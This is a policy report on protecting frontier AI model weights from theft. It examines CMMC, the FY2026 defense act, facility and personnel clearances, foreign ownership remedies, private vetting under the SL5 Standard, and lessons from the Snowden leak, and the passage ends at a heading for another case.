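The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently use multifactor authentication, enforce strong passwords or fix known flaws, although their contracts already required them to follow SP 800-171. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office found that parts of the department itself had implemented only 70 to 79 percent of the CMMC requirements on their systems that held CUI.

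More recent readiness figures come mostly from companies that sell compliance services. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) cites an October 2025 survey by one such company, CyberSheath, in which 1% of contractors felt fully prepared for the outside assessments. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two August 2026 surveys that found contractors more confident than before but less able to support that confidence with evidence. These companies have an interest in finding unprepared customers, though the audits also indicate poor readiness.

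There were also too few assessors. Roughly 80,000 companies were expected to need an outside assessment, and Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, counted only about 100 assessors in May 2026. If every company needed one assessment in three years, the work would come to:

80,000 companies ÷ 3 years ÷ 100 assessors = about 267 assessments a year each

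That is more than one every working day. In January 2025, the inspector general found that officials were authorizing assessment firms without making sure the firms met all the requirements. Training thousands of new assessors quickly would have made such lapses harder to avoid.

Cost was the department's main public reason for the suspension. The Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm up to about $593,800 with outside certification and $388,600 with self-assessment:

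$593,800 − $388,600 = $205,200

On these figures, the suspension saves a small firm about a third of the cost but removes all routine outside checks. That may be a reasonable trade for a machine shop that makes brackets, but the savings would matter little to a frontier lab.

More than half of those who responded to the department supported the pause and some reform. The strongest objections came from people close to the program. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Katie Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that self-assessment had already failed. It has an interest in keeping assessors employed, but it is right about self-assessment. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government and has been through many such assessments,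 had also called independent, in-person audits a fundamental necessity.

The government can still punish companies that lie. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government has continued to bring cases under the False Claims Act, the law it used against MORSECORP. The Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses and gives whistleblowers a share. This deters false claims, but cases usually come long after a company reports a false score, and damages don't undo the theft of model weights.

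### What CMMC could offer a lab

The outside assessment is the first thing worth borrowing, even though the government has stopped requiring it. A lab could hire an accredited firm to examine every system that holds weights, whether or not it contains CUI. The firm would find ordinary failings that the lab's own staff had overlooked or grown used to. The lab should ignore CMMC's 88-point threshold.

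CMMC also handles suppliers well. A contractor that passes protected information to a subcontractor must make sure that the subcontractor has the appropriate CMMC status, and the subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. Labs rent data centers, hire outside engineers and send models to testing firms, so they could similarly require every supplier that receives weights to meet the lab's standard and to require the same of its own suppliers. However, this rule would cover only suppliers that receive weights, so a company that sells network software to the lab, as SolarWinds did to federal agencies, might not need a certificate.

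CMMC is much weaker against a foreign intelligence service targeting a specific company. Level 2 has to be affordable for tens of thousands of firms, most of which no state will ever attack with its best people. Level 3 is better, but it still relies on a fixed list of requirements and a government assessment every three years. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, criticized such point-in-time checks in September 2026 and said that compliance does not equal security. She is right, though her department has replaced the outside checks mostly with self-assessments.

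### Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act

Seven months before the suspension, Congress ordered the department to build a more demanding framework on top of CMMC. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the framework to include cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), is probably the closest American law has come to a security standard for model weights held by private companies.

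Covered technology includes an AI system the department acquires and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. The listed components include source code, model weights, training data, evaluation software, and details of the methods and algorithms. The contractor rules apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology under an agreement with the department, so they could apply to a cloud provider as well as a lab.

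As written, the definition also covers checkpoints on a training cluster, which a cloud authorization usually leaves out. But a lab's lawyers could argue for a narrower reading, because the framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department from using AI, and the contract rules must be narrowly tailored where practicable. The definition wouldn't cover the lab's next model until the department acquired it, even if that was the model a foreign government most wanted to steal.

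Congress required security to be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of the technology "being stolen or tampered with". This avoids the main weakness of FedRAMP and CMMC, which base their requirements on the sensitivity of the government's data rather than on what the model can do.

The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to attract the most capable attackers. Its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. For a commercial contractor's unclassified weights, this would be much stricter than SP 800-171.

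The treatment of insiders is less satisfactory. The framework must cover insider threats, but the relevant clause refers to the Defense Department's workforce and does not mention the lab's researchers and administrators, who have far more opportunities to copy the weights. The department could still write rules for them, since the list of topics is not exhaustive and the strictest tier would be difficult to achieve without such rules.

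The department must draw on NIST's publications and build the framework as an extension of existing programs, including CMMC. It must then change its procurement rules to require contractors to comply. It must also weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) contrasts the act's cautious provisions with the department's AI strategy, in which moving too slowly is the greater danger. Kraus thinks Congress and the Pentagon agree more on cybersecurity than on other safety questions, but officials who dislike delay could use the requirement to weigh benefits against delay to justify weak rules.

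Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the department was due to update Congress on its progress. The law firm adds that CMMC grew out of the defense act for fiscal 2020 and took years to reach contracts. A similar delay would put the first binding rules in the early 2030s.

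The preceding section of the act has firmer dates but mainly concerns the department's own practices. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department must have a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, a deadline that also fell on June 16, and report to the armed services committees by August 31. The policy must address threats such as tampering with models and extracting them through repeated queries. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that Section 6601 separately requires the director of the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. Labs could use that guidance without a defense contract.

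Neither section requires the department to publish what it sends to Congress, so outsiders cannot easily judge its progress. After the July suspension, the department's public description of CMMC listed the 15 requirements for Level 1 and the 110 for Level 2, but none specific to AI. The suspension came less than a month after the section 1513 update was due. The department now has to extend CMMC while deciding how much of it to keep.

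### The fiscal 2027 bills

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the next defense act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee draft that would create a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, and a framework for putting new AI models into use quickly. The draft's section 1513 covers autonomous weapons and is unrelated to the 2026 act's section 1513.

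An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June calls for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems and the "core insights" needed to develop them. It would also have officials study whether the department should lead a single, highly secure project to build artificial general intelligence.

The more practical of the two is S. 4656, a Senate bill that defines the theft or exfiltration of model weights as a "covered incident" for companies that develop or provide frontier models to the department under certain contracts. Under the existing incident clause, a lab might have to report the theft of a military model but not of the commercial model it came from, because only the military model contained the government's information. The bill's definition refers to the weights of "an artificial intelligence model" and doesn't require that they contain CUI.

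## Facility clearances and foreign ownership rules for contractors

Most defense contractors now check their own protection of unclassified information. But before a company may see classified information, the government must examine its managers, owners and security arrangements under a set of rules called the National Industrial Security Program. A frontier lab can join the program only if the government needs it to, and even then the program doesn't cover the lab's commercial weights.

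### How a company gets a clearance

eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) contains the rules. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, applies them for the department and 35 other agencies. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit for Congress, estimates that DCSA covers 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts.

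A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company is eligible for access to classified information. Despite the name, it concerns the company more than the building, and thousands of cleared facilities keep no classified material on site. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a lab to adapt its model for classified work. The lab would go through roughly these steps:

1. Find a sponsor. As eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* specifies, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, which can happen as early as the bidding stage.
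2. Show that it qualifies. The lab must exist under US law, operate in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct.
3. Appoint three security officials, normally US citizens, who must get clearances themselves. A senior manager stays accountable for the facility and cannot delegate that accountability. A facility security officer runs the program day to day, and another official runs the insider threat program. One person can hold more than one of these jobs.
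4. Clear or exclude the other people with influence over the company, such as directors. The board can pass a resolution that formally shuts a director out of classified information.
5. Disclose its foreign ties, so that DCSA can judge whether a foreign party has too much power over it.
6. Sign a security agreement with the Defense Department, which commits the lab to the manual's rules and to inspections.

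If the lab wants to store classified files or process them on its own computers, it needs further approvals.

A cleared company has continuing duties. Its insider threat program must combine information from personnel, security and computer records that might point to a disloyal employee. It must report suspicious approaches to its cleared staff to DCSA, and possible espionage to the FBI. It must inspect itself at least once a year, and the senior manager must certify in writing that the problems found have been corrected. DCSA also reviews the company, sometimes without notice, and can examine any area or container the company controls. If the company cannot or will not protect classified information, DCSA can revoke its clearance.

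### What DCSA's reviews find

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities. In fiscal 2025 it completed 4,634 security reviews, so on average a facility would wait:

12,500 facilities ÷ 4,634 reviews a year = about 2.7 years

Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. GAO reports that DCSA completes less than 40 percent of its required reviews. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late.

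DCSA recorded 815 security violations in fiscal 2025. Most came from contractors' own reports and involved classified information that had ended up on an unclassified system. In September 2025 it was also tracking 1,032 open vulnerabilities, of which about 42 percent concerned procedures or training and 11 percent concerned the security of information systems. These figures don't show that contractors' computers are safe, because a missing briefing record is much easier for a reviewer to find than a foreign intelligence service hiding in a network.

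In 2023 DCSA asked for money to expand its oversight. The option it recommended would have added:

230 + 164 + 25 + 17 = 436 inspectors, computer security specialists and field managers

By September 2025, the responsible Pentagon office had implemented none of the options and had told GAO that the request lacked supporting data. DCSA gained 76 industrial security staff that year, but 42 of them went to headquarters.

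A newly cleared lab might get even less attention than the average facility. DCSA handles about 5,000 facilities that keep no classified material through a separate center, which relies heavily on remote oversight. Participants in all 12 of GAO's focus groups with DCSA's regional staff complained about the center, citing too few staff and little reduction in risk. A lab whose employees did all their classified work at government sites could fall into this group, even though its offices might hold some of the most valuable files in the country.

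### Foreign ownership, control or influence

The program's most distinctive feature for an AI lab is its treatment of foreign investors. A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. A foreign government's power counts even if the government has never used it.

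The company starts by filling in Standard Form 328, which covers its foreign ties, and must report any significant change to its answers within 30 days. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an industry complaint that one question on the revised form, about any agreements with foreign persons, takes months to answer. A lab with business customers around the world could easily have the same trouble.

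DCSA then weighs several factors together. They include the size of the foreign stake, whether a foreign government holds any of it, that country's record of spying on the United States, and the sensitivity of the information the company would see. If the concern is a loan or foreign income, DCSA can have the company change the loan, find other customers, or separate the unit that does classified work. For ownership, it has a graded set of remedies:

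| Remedy | When it may be enough | What it requires | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign owner cannot elect a director | The board identifies the owner and its shares, and certifies every year that the owner has no access to classified information | No added limits |
| Security control agreement | The foreign owner is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director | No added limits |
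| Special security agreement | The foreign owner effectively controls the company | The owner keeps a voice on the board but cannot have a majority | The most sensitive categories may need special approval |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The foreign owner effectively controls the company | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares; the owner may keep a veto over major steps such as a merger or bankruptcy | No added limits |

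A proxy agreement limits the foreign owner's control the most, leaving it almost no say in running the company, so the company can compete for any classified contract. A special security agreement lets the owner keep representation on the board, so the government may first have to determine that giving the company access to Top Secret information, Restricted Data or another especially sensitive category is consistent with national security.

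Slides from a 2023 presentation on the website of NDIA, a defense industry association, also list a "special board resolution" for cases where a minority owner lacks control and the remaining risks come from the company's operations and foreign influence.

### Applying the test to Anthropic

Anthropic is a useful example because much about its ownership is public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies it as a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, so its legal form is no obstacle. Its foreign investors would need more attention. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC (2026), helped lead a funding round that also included Temasek, owned by the Singaporean state, and MGX, a fund backed by the Abu Dhabi state. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reports that GIC is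 keeping its investment.

Large investors do not necessarily have power over Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company for as long as they stay. If none of the foreign funds can elect a director, a board resolution is the most plausible remedy. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* illustrates this remedy with a British citizen who owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock but cannot appoint anyone to its board. If one of the funds had a right to a board seat, a security control agreement would fit better. A special security agreement or a proxy agreement would make sense only if a foreign investor effectively controlled the company, which the founders' shares make unlikely.

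DCSA might still want more than the minimum. Singapore is a close security partner of the United States, but these investors answer to governments, and DCSA must consider government ownership as one factor. It could add other conditions to a board resolution, such as a special committee of executives to oversee classified work.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, foreign investors can buy them without negotiating with the company. US securities law generally requires an investor to disclose a stake above 5 percent. If the investor sends Anthropic the longer disclosure form, Schedule 13D, and the stake might lead to foreign control, Anthropic must forward the form to DCSA. Thousands of small foreign shareholders matter much less, because none of them has the power to decide company matters.

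A lab could deal with a foreign director through the exclusion resolution, but its board would have to affirm that the director will not see classified information and cannot adversely affect the company's performance of classified contracts. That would be harder to affirm for a director who helps choose the chief executive than for one who only attends four meetings a year. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, to run the company once enough founders have left. DCSA would then have to look closely at the trustees, and a remedy that suits the company today might no longer be enough.

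The lab's clearance could not cover its overseas offices, because facility clearances are available only in the United States and its territories. Staff in those offices could keep working on the commercial model.

None of these remedies protects the commercial model from the investors. A board resolution would keep GIC away from classified information but would not limit what Anthropic could tell GIC about its training methods.

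### Which labs hold clearances

The manual forbids companies to use a facility clearance in their advertising but allows them to advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, so job advertisements are some of the best public evidence of which companies hold facility clearances. Anthropic's *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, which seems to date from around August 2026, refers to "the company's Facility Security Clearances" and to classified contracts with defense and intelligence agencies. The hire would be the second on the industrial security team, which suggests a small program.

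OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* describes classified programs and the accredited rooms that house them. Another advertisement requires compliance with the manual. OpenAI almost certainly needs a clearance for this work, though neither advertisement states that it has one. Microsoft must have at least one clearance, since its cloud hosts OpenAI's models at IL6, which requires cleared facilities.

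Anthropic's case also shows that a clearance can depend on politics. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*). By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

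DCSA can end a clearance when a company no longer needs access to classified information, even if its security is excellent. The August advertisement suggests that Anthropic still had its clearances months after the order, but a safeguard for model weights should not depend on whether a company keeps a customer.

### Why commercial weights stay outside

The National Industrial Security Program is meant to protect government information as strongly at a company as at an agency. Almost every duty in its manual refers to classified information, so a DCSA inspector has few rules to apply to a commercial training cluster.

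Suppose an engineer copies a lab's best commercial model to a laptop and takes it to a foreign competitor. If the engineer has a clearance, the lab must report this to DCSA because it casts doubt on the engineer's reliability. If the engineer has no clearance and nothing on the laptop is classified, the theft may not violate the program's rules, but the lab would still have to report suspected espionage to the FBI.

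A clearance has some indirect benefits for protecting weights. The manual calls for the senior manager to make decisions using classified threat reports. A manager who learns which intelligence service is targeting the company, and how, can use that to decide what to protect first. The lab can also extend its insider threat program to everyone who handles weights. But it cannot use one classified contract to get government clearances for all of them, since the manual forbids companies from building up "a cache of cleared employees".

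### Extending the program to weights

A contract is the quickest way to bring weights under the program. If an agency classified the weights of a model built for it, the whole manual would apply to them. This would work for a military model, but not for one with millions of commercial users, because everyone with access to the weights would need a clearance and every server holding them would need approval.

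The manual offers a milder option. When a company's classified contract also covers controlled unclassified information, DCSA can review the protection of both together, provided it has told the company what criteria it will use. Weights that a lab built for the government could qualify. For its commercial weights, the lab could agree in a contract with an agency to follow similar rules in return for money or help. The government could enforce that promise as a contract term without classifying anything.

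In May 2026, the Defense Department also published a proposal to extend the foreign ownership rules to unclassified defense contracts worth more than $5 million (Friedman, Nagel and colleagues, *Got It Covered?*, 2026). The proposal exempts commercial products and services by default (Cooley, *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule*, 2026), which would presumably include ordinary access to a lab's model. But a senior official could remove the exemption where a contract puts sensitive data or systems at risk (Venable, 2026). The proposal would give the government more information about who can influence a lab, though it would not require the lab to protect its weights any better.

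Congress could go further and require every developer of sufficiently capable models to hold something like a facility clearance, with or without a government contract. Two partial precedents give organizations access to classified information without a classified contract. The Department of Homeland Security shares such information with selected organizations to protect critical infrastructure, and the Atomic Energy Act lets companies with a civilian use for Restricted Data apply for a permit to see it. Both still protect the government's information, so the new law would have to name model weights as something to protect. It would also have to provide inspectors. The few frontier labs would add little to DCSA's caseload, but inspectors used to reviewing parts manufacturers may not have the skills to review a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

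A lab that doesn't want to wait can copy much of the program. It could make one executive personally accountable for the weights and have that person sign an annual report on their security. It could ask its investors, landlords and cloud providers the questions on the foreign ties form. It could also deny directors with links to investors access to its training methods, which would cost almost nothing and would close the gap left by a board resolution.

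The lab could appoint an outside director to watch over its weights, as a security control agreement would require for classified information. But whoever controlled the lab's votes could replace a director who objected to something. In a cleared company, DCSA would learn of the change and could suspend the clearance.

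## Vetting the people who can reach the weights

A facility clearance covers a company's owners, managers and procedures, but it doesn't establish whether a particular engineer with a login to the checkpoint store can be trusted. The government uses individual security clearances for that. It also puts people who handle nuclear weapons through stricter programs that keep testing them for as long as they hold the job.

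### A Top Secret clearance

If an agency needs a lab's storage administrator to work on a classified version of the lab's model, the administrator cannot apply for a security clearance independently. RAND's guide for applicants explains that an agency must sponsor the request and that the person's duties must require access to classified information.

The administrator fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It covers about ten years of homes and jobs, as well as relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and mental health. Lying on it is a federal crime. A simpler form will eventually replace it. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform, counts only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

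Investigators then check the answers. They search police, credit and intelligence records, interview the administrator, and talk to employers, neighbors and friends, including some the administrator did not name. Intelligence agencies may add a polygraph and a psychological evaluation for their own staff. The whole procedure takes 9 to 12 months on average, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*.

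A government adjudicator weighs the results under 13 guidelines that cover subjects such as foreign influence, finances and past handling of protected information. Heavy debt counts against an applicant because it is a motive to sell secrets, though someone who is steadily paying it off may still pass. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. Applicants who fail can generally see the reasons and appeal.

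If the administrator passes the investigation, they sign a nondisclosure agreement and attend a security briefing. Whoever controls the material must still decide whether the administrator has a need-to-know, and that decision depends on local managers much more than the investigation does.

Investigators used to recheck cleared people every five years or so. Continuous vetting has now replaced nearly all of these reinvestigations, and DCSA, the agency that conducts most of the government's background checks, stopped offering them at the end of June 2026. Computers search criminal, financial and terrorism records for new entries about cleared people, who also update their forms every five years. A security officer can now learn of an arrest within days. But the automated checks can find only what someone has recorded, and an employee who comes to despise the company or agrees to do a favor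 for a foreign government may leave no trace in any database.

### Waiting times

The backlog of investigations peaked at 725,000 in April 2018 and fell to about 100,000 by January 2026, according to ClearanceJobs (2026), a careers and news site for cleared workers. It has since grown. For the quarter that ended in June, the Performance Accountability Council's main report puts the backlog at 121,000, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts it above 152,000. Neither document explains the difference. Continuous vetting is partly responsible for the growth, as the number of its alerts waiting for an investigator tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 that quarter.

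ClearanceJobs also reports DCSA's latest average times for contractors' employees:

| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Adjudication takes longer than the investigation at both levels. Older official figures usually left out the slowest tenth of cases, so they look better than these. The new figures are also approximate, since GAO found that 86 percent of the agency timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate.

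A lab might train and release a new model in the eight months before its administrator could start work. Government agencies have the same problem. CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). DCSA hopes that AI can shorten the work by making many small decisions and bringing the results to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

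About 80 percent of the government's new workers start before their vetting is complete, on a preliminary determination based on their forms, fingerprints and a few of the most useful checks. This is reasonable for a job in which access expands as trust grows, but riskier for someone who can export a checkpoint, because a spy would need that access only once.

### Reliability programs for nuclear work

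A security clearance is mainly a judgment about whether someone will protect secrets. People who work with nuclear weapons must also be fit for the job on a given day, and a loyal person who is drinking heavily or not sleeping may be unfit.

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers the people who guard, maintain and control nuclear weapons. A certifying official, often the person's commander, reviews their background investigation, medical history and work record, and interviews them. Supervisors and medical staff then watch for changes. Members must report their own problems and those of their colleagues, and the official can take someone off nuclear duties at once.

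The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program, set out in 10 CFR Part 712, covers jobs such as assembling nuclear explosives or handling enough plutonium to make one. Everyone in it needs a Q clearance. Each year they must pass a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. They also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months.

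If a supervisor has a safety or security concern about someone, that person must stop the sensitive work immediately. The regulations treat this as a precaution, not a punishment, and removal alone is not a reason to cut someone's pay. A lab could easily adopt the same rule for people who can reach weights. Colleagues would probably be more willing to report a worry about a friend if they expected the friend to spend two weeks on other work rather than lose a career.

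These programs depend heavily on honest reporting. In 2014, the Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. All of them were in the reliability program, which does little about misconduct that a whole group accepts. People may also avoid seeing a doctor if they think they will lose their certification over a diagnosis.

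Testing is costly and intrusive, so it makes sense only for a small group. A lab might reasonably annually test the few dozen people who can move whole checkpoints, but it would have trouble justifying this for every researcher who sends prompts to an unreleased model.

### The SL5 Standard's sensitivity levels

The private substitute in the SL5 Standard is a scale from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. A lab assigns a level to every position, and reviews the assignments each year. The main requirements, as Thiergart and colleagues set them out, are cumulative:

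| Level | Checks before access | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and 2 | "Private SF-86" questionnaire | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same | Increases with level | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and their references | Increases with level | Give notice of travel; acknowledge two-person approval rules |
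| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of activity on restricted systems | Follow special custodian rules; accept restrictions after leaving |

The lab rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13 months. The screening differs mainly in thoroughness, not frequency. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in any operation on the weights that requires two people's approval.

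The draft also lets only SenL-5 staff enter a Red Zone without an escort. Red Zones include every room where someone can use the protected network, so a researcher at SenL-3 or SenL-4 would need a SenL-5 escort all day. A lab could avoid this by promoting most of its research staff to SenL-5, but then the top level would no longer be a small group under close watch. Requiring SenL-5 only for the Weight Enclaves would be more practical.

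The Private SF-86 collects the same sort of information as the government form, but the lab can check it only against sources that a private company may lawfully use, which don't include FBI or CIA files. A foreign intelligence service that prepares an applicant properly will give them a real degree, a clean criminal record and references the lab can reach.

Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but admit that it may not be strong enough. The first question in the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* is whether private vetting is adequate. A later version of the control, the Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, lets labs choose between the sensitivity levels and a formal partnership with the government. It says the partnership would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority.

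Private vetting alone is almost certainly too weak against the attacker that SL5 assumes. It can still reveal invented qualifications, undisclosed business interests and a history of stealing from employers, and a lab can start it without waiting for Congress.

### Help from the government

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study, considers ways for the government to fill the gap. One is to give full clearances to lab employees in sensitive roles, even if they do no classified work. DCSA would investigate them as it does contractors and then enroll them in continuous vetting. Clearances would also make it easier to brief labs on foreign threats, although cleared staff could not repeat the details to most of their colleagues.

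The government could instead run only selected parts of the investigation, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence services, and share its findings with the lab, which would decide how to act on them. No one would receive a clearance, so the checks could cover foreign nationals. DCSA would need new authority and procedures before it could offer these checks.

The lightest option is database screening. A lab would submit the names of people seeking sensitive access, and an agency would answer "pass" or "fail" for categories such as terrorism, serious crime and foreign intelligence ties. Outside defense, port workers go through a similar check, and chemical plants once had to screen staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. The chemical program identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

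Mitch and colleagues warn that all this could add to DCSA's backlog. The number of people involved seems too small for that to be a strong objection. DCSA carried out about 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal 2025. If five labs each put forward 500 people, they would add:

2,500 ÷ 142,800 = about 1.8 percent

False alarms are a more serious problem, because spies are rare. Imagine that one of a lab's 1,000 employees is a spy, and that the screening wrongly flags 2 percent of honest people:

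999 × 0.02 = about 20 honest people flagged

Even if the check also catches the spy, about 20 of the 21 people it flags are innocent. If the lab receives only a "fail", it cannot tell the spy from the innocent people. A "pass" can also be misleading, since it means only that the government has no adverse information about the person. That result might also be useful to a foreign service whose recruit has passed.

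Tailored checks look like the best of these options for most labs. They use records that a lab lacks, don't depend on citizenship, and can give the lab enough detail to judge a doubtful case. Labs might be able to get them through the June 2026 presidential memorandum, which offers willing companies help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum cannot grant authority that only Congress can give.

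### Citizenship

Clearances are generally for US citizens only. An agency can grant a foreign national limited access to classified information for a specific purpose if the person has a rare skill, but for contractors' employees this access goes no higher than Secret.

Labs would lose many of their best people under such a rule. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked authors at a leading AI conference, estimated that in 2022 about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. So the share who came from abroad was roughly:

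100 − 37 = 63 percent

Where someone went to college is only a rough guide to their citizenship, because many of these researchers have since become US citizens. Naturalized citizens can get clearances, but adjudicators consider relatives abroad, whom a foreign government could threaten, so a researcher with parents in Beijing may face a long and uncertain investigation.

A lab cannot simply adopt the government's rule as its own policy. Federal law generally forbids private employers to turn away refugees and many permanent residents because they aren't citizens, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Civil rights law also bans discrimination based on national origin. The SL5 Task Force has not yet settled how to screen non-citizens or staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

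The damage would depend on how many jobs need direct access to the weights. If researchers can design experiments and read the results without being able to copy the model, the citizenship question matters only for custodians and some administrators. Most labs would have to rebuild their systems to make this possible.

Suspicion of a whole group can also drive away the people a lab needs. In 1999, federal prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data. Lee had copied weapons codes onto portable tapes, a serious breach, but the government never proved espionage. He spent about nine months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count, and received an apology from the judge. Asian American academic groups called for scholars to boycott jobs at the national laboratories. An AI lab that treated its Chinese-born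 staff the same way could expect some of them to leave for competitors, possibly in China.

### Employment law and staff trust

Most frontier labs are in California, which limits what an employer can ask and when. A company there generally can't ask about criminal history until it has made a conditional job offer. It needs an applicant's written permission before hiring a firm to investigate their character, and employees can see and correct the personal data the company holds on them. The state also restricts credit checks but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which should cover most people who handle weights.

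The government's vetting process can include polygraphs, but a 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using them to screen applicants. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue for violations. California voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a lab's "restrictions after leaving" there would have to focus on protecting secrets.

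Vetting is still possible, but a lab with offices in several states and countries needs different procedures in each, and an attacker can look for the office with the weakest vetting.

Monitoring has drawbacks even where it is legal. Recording which files an administrator opens is easy to defend, but reading private messages or tracking friendships is much harder, and it would give managers information about union organizing, illness and complaints to regulators. Tools for finding spies can also be used to find whistleblowers. If employees believe a lab uses them that way, they will probably stop reporting their own mistakes and their worries about colleagues, which are the reports an insider threat program needs most.

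A sensible compromise would be to monitor the weights closely while intruding as little as possible on the staff's private lives. A Weight Enclave could log every action for a separate team to review, with written limits on what else that team may look at. This would also have helped in the two best-known cases of cleared insiders who leaked.

### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden worked on computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii while employed by contractors. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of secret files about American surveillance. A House committee later said he had taken about 1.5 million documents, a number he disputes.

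Snowden held a Top Secret clearance, and a private company, USIS, had reinvestigated him in 2011. Officials who reviewed that reinvestigation after the leak found that USIS had not properly followed up an earlier security violation and had learned little from anyone except his mother and his girlfriend. The Justice Department separately accused USIS of submitting at least 665,000 incomplete investigations as finished. USIS had an incentive to do this because the government paid it for completed cases. In 2015 the company settled by giving up at least $30 million in payments.

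A better investigation might still have cleared Snowden. He acted out of conviction and had no obvious debts or criminal record, so continuous vetting probably wouldn't have produced an alert either. The larger failure was in access and monitoring. His job was to maintain systems, but he could read and copy a vast amount of material that the job did not require. The NSA had not yet installed its newest monitoring software at the Hawaii site, reportedly because the site lacked the network capacity to run it.

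The NSA afterward announced plans to cut the number of its system administrators by about 90 percent and to require a second person for some sensitive tasks. A 2016 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not fully carried out several of its reforms, including the reduction in privileged access. The government also moved faster toward continuous vetting, partly because of Snowden and partly because a cleared contractor had shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard the same year.

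### Jack Teixeira

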